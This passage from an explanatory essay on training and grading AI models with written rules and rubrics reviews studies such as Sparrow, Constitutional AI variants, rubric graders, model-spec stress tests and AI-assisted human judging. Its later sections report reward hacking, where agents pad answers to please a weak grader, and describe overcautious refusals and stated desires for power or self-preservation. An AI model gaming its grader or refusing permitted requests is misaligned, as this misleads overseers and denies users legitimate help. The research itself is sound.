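People still decide what the criteria should protect. Mu and colleagues' experiments at OpenAI assumed that the relevant people had already agreed on which requests to refuse and how, and their paper doesn't cover how to reach that agreement. Clinicians wrote HealthBench's criteria. In Gunjal and colleagues' tests, a model could write lists of criteria that worked about as well, but only if it had a good reference answer.

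People also check the graders. Xie and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with their own on 600 judgements, and the labels matched on 90.9% of them, weighted by importance. Most disagreements were about softer qualities such as clarity and completeness. Jia and colleagues tested changes to their general guide against about 2,000 human preferences. Experts reviewed proposed changes to the subject-specific guides, settled the ambiguous cases and approved each revision.

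This work needs fewer people than Sparrow's ratings did, but they need more expertise. It also concentrates influence in that small group. Raters in a large pool judge unclear cases somewhat differently from one another, but a single grader applies the same reading of "judgmental" to every conversation, and a handful of researchers decide whether that reading is right.

### Shared blind spots, cost and consistency

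The main reason to keep people involved in judging is that a grader model may make the same mistakes as the agent. If both models learned the same false claim about a drug, the agent will state it, the grader will pass it, and training will reward the mistake. Mu and colleagues warn that handing safety judgements to models can magnify the models' biases, and that using similar graders for training and testing can produce errors in both. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the grader for both.

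Tests with other judges give some idea of the risk. Xie and colleagues' best agent nearly tripled its rubric score when graded by GPT-4o, whose labels had trained the probe. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice science test, which needs no judge, rose from 33.5% to 38.8%. The two tests measure different things, and training of this kind adds little new knowledge, so the smaller gain doesn't prove that the larger one was inflated. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs, members of the research team preferred the trained agent to the original in 72 cases, and GPT-4o did in 80. In the 72 pairs where neither called a tie, they agreed on 69. So the agent did improve, at least on science questions. These tests don't measure how often an agent and its grader make the same mistake about a subject that the human checkers also know little about.

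However, language-model graders are much cheaper than human raters. Xie and colleagues paid about $2.43 for 3,766 GPT-4o judgements, less than a tenth of a cent each, while Hosking and colleagues' raters earned about 3p per check. Revision is also much faster with graders. If a criterion is badly worded, a developer can rewrite it and have the grader rescore every reply. With human raters, the developer may have to collect the labels again. Using graders also means that people don't have to read thousands of threats.

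Consistency is a more mixed benefit. A grader doesn't get tired, so it applies the hundredth criterion as carefully as the first. But if it misreads a rule, it will misread it the same way each time. Its errors then don't cancel out as independent raters' errors partly do, and the agent can learn the misreading perfectly. Human raters can share errors too, so using them instead wouldn't necessarily avoid the problem.

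It makes sense to have graders judge most replies and people check their work, but the checks have to include enough violations. If 2% of replies break a rule, a random sample of 518 will contain about ten violations. If a grader catches eight of those ten, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Mu and colleagues avoided this shortage by generating faulty replies on purpose, but deliberate faults may be easier to spot than those of a trained agent. Sparrow's probing task can supply the violations that a random sample lacks, with labels that don't come from the grader being tested.

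## How specific should rules be, how many are workable, and what if they conflict?

Automated graders can check every reply against hundreds of rules, which Sparrow's human raters could never have done, but that doesn't settle whether a developer should write hundreds. Glaese and colleagues note that narrower rules seem easier to apply and that a rule can usually be divided further, but that a person can keep only a handful in mind at once. So when they had raters judge conversations again, they limited them to five rules per dialogue.

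Because of this limit, a developer who wants two opinions on each of 23 rules needs ten sittings, and someone has to read the whole dialogue in each one. With 1,000 rules, the developer would need 400 sittings. The rule model would also need more computation. For a dialogue of 1,500 tokens and rules of 30 tokens each, it would process 31,500 tokens for 1,000 rules, compared with 2,190 for 23. Glaese and colleagues found that their rule model worked well with 23 rules, but they expected that hundreds or thousands would require changes to its design.

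A list of rules won't cover every harm, however long it is. When Sparrow's raters tried to elicit harm in general, at least 19 of their dialogues, between 3% and 4%, contained a harm that none of the specific harm rules covered. All 19 involved misinformation or hazardous information. The team could have written rules for these harms, but it only knew the rules were missing because it had also asked a vague question.

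### One principle instead of many

The opposite approach is to give the model a general aim and let it work out the details. Kundu, Bai and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023). They wanted to discourage the model from saying that it wants power, wants to preserve itself, wants to copy itself, likes taking risks, or insists on having an identity of its own.

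For the specific approach, the team wrote four principles against each of the five. For the general approach, they wrote nine versions of "do what's best for humanity", such as asking which reply is less of a threat to humanity. They trained preference models on a language model's choices, as in Constitutional AI. In the cleanest comparison, only the principles differed, while the questions and replies stayed the same.

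The team then tested the preference models on nine sets of questions, each with one harmless answer and one risky answer. The specific principles did slightly better on average. On some sets the general principle did nearly as well, but on statements about identity it favoured the harmless answer only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less closely connected to the good of humanity. The general principle also worked only with the largest preference model, which had 175 billion parameters. That threshold comes from 2023 and may not apply to newer models.

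The general principle did better on ordinary harmfulness, which was tested on 500 pairs of replies where four crowdworkers had agreed which reply was less harmful. A preference model trained with the general principle on a wider range of questions beat one trained on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. This is the paper's best evidence for general principles, because nobody had written a principle about insults or illegal advice.

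The team then trained one agent on the general principle and human judgements of helpfulness, and another on Anthropic's usual, longer constitution and the same kind of helpfulness data. Crowdworkers rated the general-principle agent nearly as harmless as the other and equally helpful. It also expressed much less desire for power or survival, but that difference may have come from the questions used in training rather than the principle. Its preference model was trained on 97,706 comparisons about traits like these, while the other agent's preference model learned about harm from attempts to provoke toxic or illegal replies.

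The general approach still depended on a specific list, because a model generated the questions from 44 examples about the original five traits. Someone had to decide what to test the agent on, even though the principle mentioned none of those traits.

### Predictability, coverage and correction

Agents trained on the general principle, which told them to do what is best for humanity, became neutral about almost everything. When asked whether it would say that "we should welcome immigrants into our country", one replied that an AI system shouldn't express opinions on such issues. Some developers would be happy with that, but few would have predicted it from the principle's wording. Kundu and colleagues warn that a model trained this way can seem reliably harmless and still fail in unpredictable ways.

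They also see a "potentially huge problem" in leaving the model to decide what is good for humanity. The model's interpretation depends on the text it learned from and probably varies with language and era. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* adds that any resulting bias towards particular viewpoints is hard to detect before the system is in use. Mu and colleagues at OpenAI objected to general guidelines for a similar reason.

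Specific rules make an agent's behavior more predictable than general principles do. A user who reads "Do not offer financial advice" knows roughly what will happen if they ask which fund to buy. Specific rules are also easier to correct. If Sparrow refused to explain what an index fund is, its developers would know which rule to reword. If an agent trained for the good of humanity refused, it would be hard to tell which of the nine statements was responsible. General principles cover more, since they apply to cases nobody foresaw.

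Kundu and colleagues conclude that both specific and general principles are useful, and Sparrow's own list combined narrow rules with two broad ones. Developers can sensibly write specific rules for faults that are serious, known and easy to point to, and use a general principle to look for others. If they keep finding the same fault this way, they can write a specific rule for it.

How a rule is phrased may matter as much as how narrow it is. For *C3AI*, researchers at Nokia Bell Labs and Cambridge had a language model choose between two replies in 1,800 conversations, using each of 185 principles in turn. Its choices matched people's more closely when a principle described good behaviour ("choose the response that is most reliable") than when it described bad behaviour ("least unreliable"). After training, however, models followed the negative principles better than the positive ones, a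 tentative result from a single case study on safety. Most of Sparrow's rules begin with "do not", so they may work better for training than for choosing between replies.

### Choosing five rules out of a hundred

A long list of rules is easier to use if the judge sees only those relevant to the conversation. Constitutional AI draws one principle at random, which works with 16 general principles. But if only five of 100 specific rules apply to a conversation, a random draw will pick an irrelevant rule 95% of the time.

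Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, choose the rules on which two replies differ most. They had GPT-4 write 400 safety rules and used an algorithm to keep the 100 least similar in meaning. A language model then scores both replies on every rule from 0 to 1. If $\psi_i(A)$ and $\psi_i(B)$ are the scores of the two replies on rule $i$, the method picks the five rules with the highest values of

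$$|\psi_i(A) - \psi_i(B)| + \gamma \cdot \text{sim}(x, u_i)$$

Here $\text{sim}(x, u_i)$ measures how close rule $u_i$ is in meaning to the user's message $x$, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of that similarity. The second term prevents a rule on sexual harassment from being chosen for a conversation about putting out a fire. The reply with the higher average score on the five chosen rules is preferred.

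Scoring both replies on 100 rules takes 200 judgements, which is too many to make for every comparison. The team therefore trained a classifier, the Rule Adapter, to predict which five rules the full procedure would choose, reducing each comparison to ten judgements.

The choice of rules can change which reply wins. Suppose B leads A by 0.3 on each of five rules, a total of 1.5, and A leads B by 0.02 on each of the other 95, a total of 1.9. Averaging all 100 rules favours A, while using only the five largest differences favours B. B is the right choice if the small differences are noise, but if they reflect slight, real carelessness throughout B's reply, using only the largest differences discards useful evidence.

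Li and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, choosing the rules on which the two replies' scores differ most gives the most information about which reply is truly better. In practice, a large difference may be a grading error. If the grader wrongly reports a large difference on 2% of the 95 irrelevant rules, about two of those rules could be among the five chosen. The relevance term should remove some of them.

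The team's 8-billion-parameter reward model had the highest safety score on the RewardBench leaderboard on 25 January 2025, ahead of more than 160 others, some many times larger. The other models also differed in their training data and starting models, so the ranking doesn't show how much the choice of rules contributed. The method is also designed to compare replies, so if both give the same forbidden advice, the difference on that rule is zero and the rule will probably not be used. A developer who wants to know how often an agent breaks a rule still has to check that rule directly.

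### Learning a short list from preferences

Another way to get a manageable list is to derive it from people's choices. *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) starts with pairs of replies where the preferred one is known. A language model writes criteria that might explain the preference, then judges the pair using those criteria. If it picks the wrong reply, it revises the criteria and tries again, up to ten times.

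This produces a large pool with many repetitions. After every ten pairs, a program selects the criteria that add the most new meaning. It represents each criterion as a list of numbers, called an embedding, such that similar meanings get similar numbers, and calculates the coding rate of the set:

$$C = \frac{1}{2} \ln \det\left(I + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 |R|} E^\top E\right)$$

$E$ holds the embeddings, $|R|$ is the number of criteria, and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance the team set to 0.5. The determinant (det) grows when the embeddings point in different directions. If each embedding has length 1, a single criterion has a coding rate of 0.80. Adding a duplicate leaves it at 0.80, while adding an unrelated criterion raises it to 1.10. If a third criterion then repeats the first, the rate falls to 1.07, because the formula divides by the number of criteria. The program can therefore detect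 when more criteria have stopped helping.

It stopped after 70 pairs with about 60 criteria, which a model then organised under five headings. The table shows how often Qwen3-32B picked the best reply on the RewardBench 2 benchmark with different guidance.

| Guidance | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.6% |
| Criteria picked at random from the pool | 79.1% |
| Criteria picked by coding rate, as a plain list | 81.1% |
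| The same criteria under five headings | 82.3% |
| An existing prompt written by people (Arena-Hard) | 83.2% |

More than half of the improvement came from having any criteria, even randomly chosen ones. The handwritten prompt in the last row did slightly better than the learned criteria on this test, but over four benchmarks the learned criteria averaged 86.3% and the handwritten prompt 82.9%.

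The team emphasises how little data the method needs. With the learned criteria, the smaller Qwen3-8B scored 80.9% on RewardBench 2. A reward model built on the same base and trained on 26 million pairs scored 78.2%, though another model in its series, built on a different base, scored 86.5%. Qwen3-8B also scored 74.4% without any criteria, so most of its ability to judge came from its earlier training.

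Criteria learned this way also reproduce the faults in raters' choices. If raters preferred a warm reply that diagnosed someone's chest pain, the procedure might explain that choice with a criterion that favours confident diagnoses. A developer could at least read that criterion and delete it, which isn't possible with a preference hidden in a reward model's parameters. The team says that criteria from general conversation may not suit specialised areas such as adversarial safety, where Sparrow's harm rules matter most.

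*C3AI* instead shortened an existing constitution from 58 principles to 15. It used a method that psychologists use to remove redundant questions from personality tests, and the method also sorted the principles into six groups. A model trained on the 15 principles still did well on safety tests and kept its ability in reasoning and mathematics.

### One fault counted several times

Repeating a rule in a list wastes time and can change which reply wins. Suppose a checklist for a maths question has seven items. Three require brevity in different words (the answer should be concise, contain no unnecessary detail and get to the point), one requires correctness, and the other three cover politeness, layout and grammar. A correct but long-winded reply fails the three brevity items and scores 4/7, or 0.57, while a short, wrong reply fails only the correctness item and scores 6/7, or 0.86.

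Merging the three items on brevity leaves five, and both replies now score 4/5. Correctness still deserves more weight than layout, but now the developer can decide how much. In the longer list, brevity had three times the weight of correctness because three items covered brevity.

In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the criteria that language models had written for particular requests were redundant. Most requests had at least seven criteria. When the team deleted a few at random from the training data and retrained the reward model, its accuracy changed by at most 0.42 percentage points from a starting value of 95.65%. They conclude that many of the criteria were redundant.

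That is plausible, but the test can't distinguish a useless criterion from a duplicated one. If two criteria both ask for a correct answer, deleting one does no harm, but deleting both might. A model that is right over 95% of the time may also recognise the better reply without much help from the list. And overall benchmark accuracy doesn't show whether repetition changed the verdict in particular cases, as it did in the maths example.

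Their remedy is to study the replies before writing any criteria. A model first decides which aspects matter for the request, such as logic or safety, and assesses each reply on them. It must quote the words in the request and the reply that support each assessment. A second step turns the differences between the two replies into a few criteria. The team keeps these only if a judge using them picks the reply that people preferred.

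They trained a model to write criteria from 3,000 such examples. With its criteria, an 8-billion-parameter judge that had no further training averaged 85.8% on three benchmarks, compared with 83.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model that also used criteria. The lists were shorter but also came from a more careful analysis, so the higher score could come from removing repetition, writing better criteria, or both.

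### When two rules pull apart

Rules can conflict even when none of them repeats another. One of Sparrow's helpfulness rules requires the agent to answer the user's question, and another rule forbids medical advice. Suppose a user took an allergy tablet an hour ago, is still sneezing, and asks whether to take another. This table gives invented estimates of the probability that each reply follows each rule.

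| Reply | Answers the question | Follows the medical rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to take a second tablet | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Declines and suggests asking a doctor | 0.15 | 0.97 |
| Explains how the tablets work, says where the leaflet gives the maximum dose, and suggests asking a doctor | 0.60 | 0.85 |

With equal weights, the third reply has the highest average, 0.73. If answering counts three times as much as the medical rule, the first reply comes out on top with the same score. The developer could instead rank the rules, first excluding any reply that scores too low on the medical rule and then picking the best answer from the rest. With a cut-off of 0.8, this picks the third reply, and with 0.9 only the refusal is left. So the result of even a strict ranking depends on how sure the developer wants to be that a reply follows the more important rule.

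This conflict arose in Sparrow's evaluation. Raters had said that some medical questions needed an answer with evidence, but Sparrow declined to answer them. Glaese and colleagues counted these refusals as correct. Their rules implied a priority that those raters hadn't seen.

Developers can change such priorities after collecting the data, just as they can change the weights. Glaese and colleagues point to earlier work that writes a policy as an expression tree, which combines separate judgements with "and", "or" and "not". For the allergy question, a developer might require that a reply

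- follows the medical rule, and
- either answers the question or says where the user can find the answer.

The bare refusal now fails unless "ask a doctor" counts as saying where to find the answer, and the third reply passes. The developer can reuse the existing ratings for the first two judgements and needs new ones only for the third.

This works for conflicts someone has noticed. With 23 rules there are 253 pairs to check, with 100 there are 4,950, and with 1,000 there are nearly half a million. Two rules may also look compatible until an unusual request makes them conflict.

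### Searching for conflicts automatically

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), including researchers from Anthropic, used language models to search for such requests. They wanted to find faults in model specifications, the long documents in which companies set out how their models should behave.

The researchers started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations and drew 150,000 random pairs, such as business effectiveness and social equity. Three models wrote requests in which an assistant would have to favour one value over the other, along with versions in which the user already leaned towards one side. After removing failed attempts, the researchers had more than 410,000 requests, about 300,000 of which were clearly distinct.

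Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. A grader scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 for extreme opposition to 6 for extreme support. The team measured disagreement by the standard deviation of these scores. At least two models disagreed significantly on over 220,000 requests, and most of the models disagreed widely on more than 70,000.

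These numbers don't count contradictions. They also don't show how often conflicts arise in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the requests to force a choice. To connect disagreement with a specification, the researchers had three language models check answers from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published Model Spec. They flagged an answer if at least two of the three checking models found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

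| 1,000 requests drawn from | At least one model flagged | All five flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| Those that divided the twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| Those that divided the five OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The last column matters most to the argument because if five models give different answers and all of them break the specification, perhaps no answer would satisfy it. Such cases were nearly five times as common where the OpenAI models disagreed, but every kind of failure was more common there. Among requests with at least one flagged answer, all five were flagged in 4.6% of cases in the general sample and 6.2% in the last sample, a difference that could easily be chance. Disagreement is therefore a good way to find troublesome requests, but a person still has to read them to see whether the rules conflict or the models failed.

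When Zhang and colleagues read some of them, they found conflicts. Under the Model Spec, models should assume that users have good intentions, but the spec also restricts dangerous information. If a request could come from a legitimate researcher or from someone planning harm, refusing breaks the first principle and answering may break the second. In other cases, the spec wasn't detailed enough. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, every model refused to explain how to make a gun. Some models suggested safer forms of protection, while others offered no alternative, yet all the answers passed.

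The three checking models often interpreted the same text differently. Over 5,000 answers, one flagged 48.1% and the other two about 36%. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.42 on a scale similar to alpha, close to the 0.37 that Sparrow's raters reached on general harm. In one dispute, a user asked exactly how a bank assesses the risk of a loan, and the model gave a simplified teaching example. One checker flagged this as financial advice without the necessary disclaimer, under a section headed "Avoid regulated advice". Another classified it as only an educational example. Sparrow's financial rule, which makes an exception for general questions about investment, could lead to the same disagreement.

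The method can miss conflicts that every model resolves in the same way. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Refusing fits the specification's requirement for factual accuracy, but the researchers argue that it violates another principle, that models should present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. A search based only on disagreement would have missed this request, and the team found it because the checkers flagged all five refusals.

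Zhang and colleagues recommend clearer definitions, more examples and explicit treatment of borderline cases. Each addition can settle a dispute like the one about the loan, but rule writers also have to check it against everything already there. Adding one rule to a set of 100, for example, creates 100 new pairs to check for conflicts.

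## What does judging rule by rule miss?

Even a clear and consistent list of rules only helps with faults that someone thought to name and that a rater can recognise in a single conversation. Sparrow's developers looked for harms that such a list would miss. Later researchers studied how an agent can learn to score well on a list of criteria without giving better answers.

### Harms that nobody listed

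Glaese and colleagues report finding the 19 dialogues with unlisted harms among 566 in which raters tried to elicit harm in general, but they give the total as 540 when describing the experiment. They don't explain the difference, which barely changes the share of dialogues with unlisted harms.

The team first picked out dialogues where the ratings pointed to harm in general but not to a particular rule. In 31 of them, the person who had held the conversation reported harm, but there was no specific rule that both later raters marked as broken. In five more, that person reported no harm but both later raters did, again without both marking the same specific rule. One author then confirmed that 19 of these 36 dialogues contained new kinds of harm.

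In eight cases, the agent gave advice on killing people or on suicide. In two, it failed to direct a suicidal user to a helpline, and in another it didn't warn a user who seemed to be the target of grooming. It also endorsed theft, recommended white lies, claimed that climbers don't need breathing apparatus on Everest, and pretended to know what a user's husband had searched for online.

The count of 19 is only a rough measure of the harms the list left out. One of them was a racial slander, which the existing rule against hateful comments about someone's identity should have covered, so the raters may have missed it. But the search would have overlooked any dialogue that contained both a listed harm and an unlisted one. The conversations were also with the prompted model, so they don't show how often the trained agent caused such harms.

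Another similarity between the helpline and grooming cases is that the agent did harm by leaving something out. Most of Sparrow's rules couldn't catch this because they are prohibitions, which an agent can't break by leaving something out. The rule on medical advice is an exception because it requires the agent to suggest seeing a doctor.

The best reply to this objection is that specific rules can be combined with broader judgments. Raters found these cases using the general harm rule, and an overall preference score can penalise a bad reply even if no rule describes what is wrong with it. But averaging over 23 rules dilutes the general one, and the preference raters saw few provocative conversations. In the final test, which produced the 8% violation rate, raters probed only 18 of the rules. The general harm rule wasn't among them, so the test couldn't show whether the trained agent still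 caused harms that the list had missed. A developer could find out by having raters probe the general harm rule again after each round of training.

### Patterns across many replies

A rater can recognise an instance harm in a single reply, but a distributional harm appears only in the pattern over many replies. Glaese and colleagues give the example of an agent that never says women make bad scientists but rarely mentions a woman when users ask about notable scientists. Each answer that names a man follows the rule on stereotypes, so the agent can get a perfect score on that rule however rarely it names a woman.

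Training can make such a pattern stronger. In theory, the policy that earns the most reward under a KL penalty gives each reply a probability of

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\rho$ is the starting model's probability, $r$ the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model names a woman 20% of the time, and the reward model scores answers that name a man 0.1 points higher, perhaps because raters recognise more of the names. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the odds of naming a woman are divided by about 2.7, and the share falls to about 8%. A small bias in the scores has more than halved how often women appear, without a single rule violation.

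The Sparrow team tested whether the agent relied on stereotypes. One of its tests was *BBQ* (2021), a set of questions about short stories involving people from different social groups. In the ambiguous questions, the story doesn't contain the answer. For example, it might mention a grandfather and his grandson and ask which of them struggled with a phone. The correct answer is "I don't know". The bias score for these questions is

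$$s = (1 - a) \times \frac{M_R - M_C}{M_R + M_C}$$

where $a$ is the share of correct answers, $M_R$ is the number of answers that reinforce a stereotype, and $M_C$ is the number that go against one. A model scores 0 if it always says "I don't know" or if its guesses go equally in both directions. The last row of the table divides the bias score by the error rate, to estimate how strongly the guesses leaned towards stereotypes.

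| Ambiguous questions | Prompted model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 87% | 65% |
| Bias score | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Lean of the guesses (estimated) | 0.38 | 0.29 |

The bias score doubled because the trained model guessed nearly three times as often. Its guesses don't seem to lean further towards stereotypes than before, although the estimates are rough because the published scores are rounded averages over several categories. The result is still worse for people in the stereotyped groups, because the model now makes more unfounded claims about them. The score rose in 10 of the 11 categories, with some of the larger increases for age, disability and physical appearance.

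Two other tests asked the models to identify whom a pronoun referred to, in sentences such as "The mechanic told the customer she had fixed the car". On one, the bias score rose from 0.06 to 0.10. On the harder part of the other, both models were about 36 percentage points more likely to be right when the answer fitted a stereotype, so training made little difference.

We can't tell whether the rules caused the increase in bias, because the team compared the prompted model with one trained on both rules and preferences, and training on either could have discouraged "I don't know". Raters may prefer a reply that gives an answer, and one helpfulness rule requires the agent to address the user's question. The test conditions were also unusual, since the prompted model answered "I don't know" to every BBQ question until the team showed it five worked examples. BBQ covers only stereotypes from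 English-speaking culture in the United States, so it provides little evidence about bias elsewhere.

Evidence from web searches also had mixed effects. On one set of trivia questions, it made the agent more accurate about people of every gender, country and occupation the team examined. But better answers don't guarantee that the agent treats groups more equally. Across three sets of questions, the evidence sometimes created a link between accuracy and gender, country or occupation, and sometimes removed one.

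Developers can deal with this by measuring patterns separately, for example by asking for a notable scientist a thousand times and counting the women. Written principles may also help, since the model that Huang and colleagues trained on the public's constitution had lower bias scores than its counterpart. Turning a pattern into a rule for single replies is harder. "Include women when you list notable people" would improve answers about scientists, but the agent couldn't follow it when asked to list US presidents.

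### Faults that raters can't see

Sparrow's method covers only harms that raters can detect "without significant help". This excludes many matters that require expertise, and even the questions left to non-experts can be subtle. The paper's authors needed to correct one another to judge the dating conversation described earlier.

Factual errors are a larger problem. Some of the authors checked 100 ordinary conversations with Sparrow against outside sources and judged about 80% of its answers true or mostly true. The paid raters usually didn't look for such errors, because they were judging whether an answer was plausible and supported by evidence, not whether it was true.

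Glaese and colleagues propose that language models should help people judge. In a debate, two models point out flaws in each other's statements and a human rater decides which is right. Suppose a user says that someone slapped them, and the agent replies that they can sue for battery. One model could argue that this is only general information about the law. The other could quote the reply to show that it applies the law to the user's own case. The rater then has to check a specific objection, which should be easier than finding one. Glaese and colleagues also wanted people and models to work together to clarify what a rule means.

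When the Sparrow paper appeared, the evidence for this kind of help was mixed. One study found that model-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries, while another found that explanations didn't improve accuracy. Later experiments give a better idea of which kinds of help work.

### Evidence helps more than verdicts

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Working alone, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote was right 80.6%. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7%, but it did worse than people on the 280 sentences it was least confident about. Letting people decide those sentences and the AI decide the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%. This figure may be slightly too high, because the team chose the confidence threshold that worked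 best on the same sentences.

The team then gave raters different parts of the AI's output to help with the difficult sentences. Only search results and quoted evidence clearly helped, raising individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict made raters more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong, because they trusted it too much. Showing raters a simple debate, with one case for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate", did not improve accuracy. The combined system reached 91.3% accuracy when it used majority votes from raters who had seen the evidence.

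Evidence no longer helped when the team later tested the same pool of raters, who had become better at the task. Showing them the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate than giving them no help. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also finds, in two studies of human judges, that it is hard to provide useful help with an AI that is usually but not always right.

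A study of American courts comes closer to judging rule by rule. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) had 66 law students check debt-collection cases against seven separate legal requirements, such as whether a sworn statement supports the amount owed. Some students had an AI assistant that gave a recommendation on each requirement and highlighted the supporting passage in the court files. On average across the requirements, students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster. The gains were largest for requirements that involved a lot of searching through documents.

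These students saw the AI's verdicts and still benefited from the evidence. One likely reason is that a line in the court file can often settle whether a requirement is met, while a web page may itself be wrong. Sparrow's rules are more like the legal requirements in this respect. An assistant could highlight a sentence that might be financial advice, and the rater could read it and decide. But highlighting wouldn't settle what counts as advice. Even with detailed legal guidelines, the law students who prepared the study's answer key had agreement scores of 0.50 to 0.77 on the five requirements for which a score could be calculated.

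Deciding which law a social-media post breaks is another similar task. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) compares ordinary AI explanations with "evaluative AI", which usually presents evidence for and against the options instead of recommending one. When the AI was right, people chose the correct legal provision in 86.7% of cases with ordinary explanations and 82.0% with evaluative AI, a difference that could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, people were less accurate with both, especially if its answer was nearly right, but accuracy fell less with evaluative AI. People took longer to decide with evaluative AI.

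### Does debate work?

Carro, Mester and colleagues (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 2026) tested longer debates on little-known developments in science and technology. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, over three rounds. About half the human judges began with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

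The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. In a separate group, which heard from a single adviser arguing for one statement, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. This is encouraging, but the debate group started ten points lower, so part of its improvement may just be a return towards 50%, which would also happen if judges changed their answers at random. After the debate, the judges in that group still chose the false statement in about 42% of cases.

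Discussing a debate after reading it didn't make people more accurate. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. The researchers got better results by combining people's separate answers and giving more weight to confident judges. With this method, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. This is some evidence against the Sparrow team's idea that subtle cases need discussion, although these groups talked for only three to ten minutes and judged facts rather than rules.

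Debates helped language-model judges less consistently. With no beliefs supplied in advance, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. So developers who use language models as graders can't assume that a debate will correct the graders' mistakes.

The most promising option for Sparrow would be to show raters relevant quotations and let them reach their own verdicts. Participants in these experiments did not judge whether a chatbot had broken a rule, so a developer would need to compare assisted and unassisted raters on that task, and repeat the comparison as the raters gained experience.

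### High scores for worse answers

An agent can also learn to satisfy the criteria in ways that nobody wanted. In one of Sparrow's published conversations, a user kept insisting that women are bad drivers. Sparrow replied to three of the user's remarks with the same sentence, saying that it wasn't a person and had no opinions. The sentence follows the rule against claiming opinions but is still a poor reply, because it doesn't answer the user or challenge the stereotype. One conversation doesn't show that training caused Sparrow to reply this way.

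Reward hacking is when an agent increases its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied this at the data company Scale AI. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and scientific questions, each with its own list of weighted criteria. Some versions learned from a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and others from a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models then checked the graders' decisions.

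The team looked at criteria that the grader had newly marked as met since the previous check, 25 training steps earlier, and calculated the share that all three frontier models rejected. If the grader credits 100 new criteria of equal weight and all three models reject the same 40, the rate is 40%.

| Grader | Subject | New credits rejected, first check | Last check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 39% | 65% |
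| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 63% | 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15–21% throughout | |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19–28% throughout | |

A rising rate doesn't by itself prove that the agent is exploiting the grader more. Suppose the grader wrongly credits 40 criteria at every check, while real improvements fall from 60 to 20 as the agent runs out of easy things to learn. The rate rises from 40% to 67% even though the number of errors hasn't changed. But the agent trained on medical questions with the weak grader also got worse on HealthBench, the separate test with criteria written by clinicians. Its score peaked after 200 training steps, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. The agent trained with the stronger grader kept improving.

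The two graders wrongly credited criteria in three ways. In 36% of these cases, the reply met only part of the criterion. In 35%, it only implied what the criterion required, and in 29% it was on roughly the right topic but didn't make the required point. Both graders made these mistakes in nearly the same proportions, although the weak one made about seven times as many.

A careless grader might pass a reply that recommends a treatment and then suggests seeing a doctor, because it meets one part of Sparrow's medical rule. Splitting the rule into its parts would make this mistake less likely, though developers would then have to adjust the weights.

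### When the grader is right and the list is wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues found a second problem that better grading can't fix. They had the three frontier models compare answers from the medical agent trained with the stronger grader with answers from the original model. These judges preferred the trained agent on 85.8% of questions when they saw the criteria, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. The table shows how training changed the ratings the judges gave without seeing the criteria, on a scale from 1 to 7.

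| Quality | Change |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

This probably happened because the lists mostly rewarded answers for including things. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, about 90% of the weight was for content, disclaimers or formatting that should be present, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. Suppose a list gives one point for each of nine facts and one point for containing no errors. A long answer with eight of the facts and a false claim scores 8, while a short, accurate answer with five of the facts scores 6. During training, the agent's answers did become longer and contain more false claims.

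This evidence is strong but incomplete. The same three models judged with and without the criteria, so the reversal doesn't come from using different judges. But no people took part in the comparison, and the models' judgments may have favored brevity more than a patient's or doctor's would. The team trained each version only once and didn't test whether adding more criteria about errors would solve the problem.

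Sparrow's list has the opposite imbalance because it consists mostly of prohibitions, which an agent can satisfy by saying very little. An agent can satisfy criteria that require content by adding more of it. Sparrow's preference score discourages empty replies, and its length penalty discourages padding. A developer who combines both kinds of rule needs to check for both empty and padded replies.

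### Ways to prevent reward hacking

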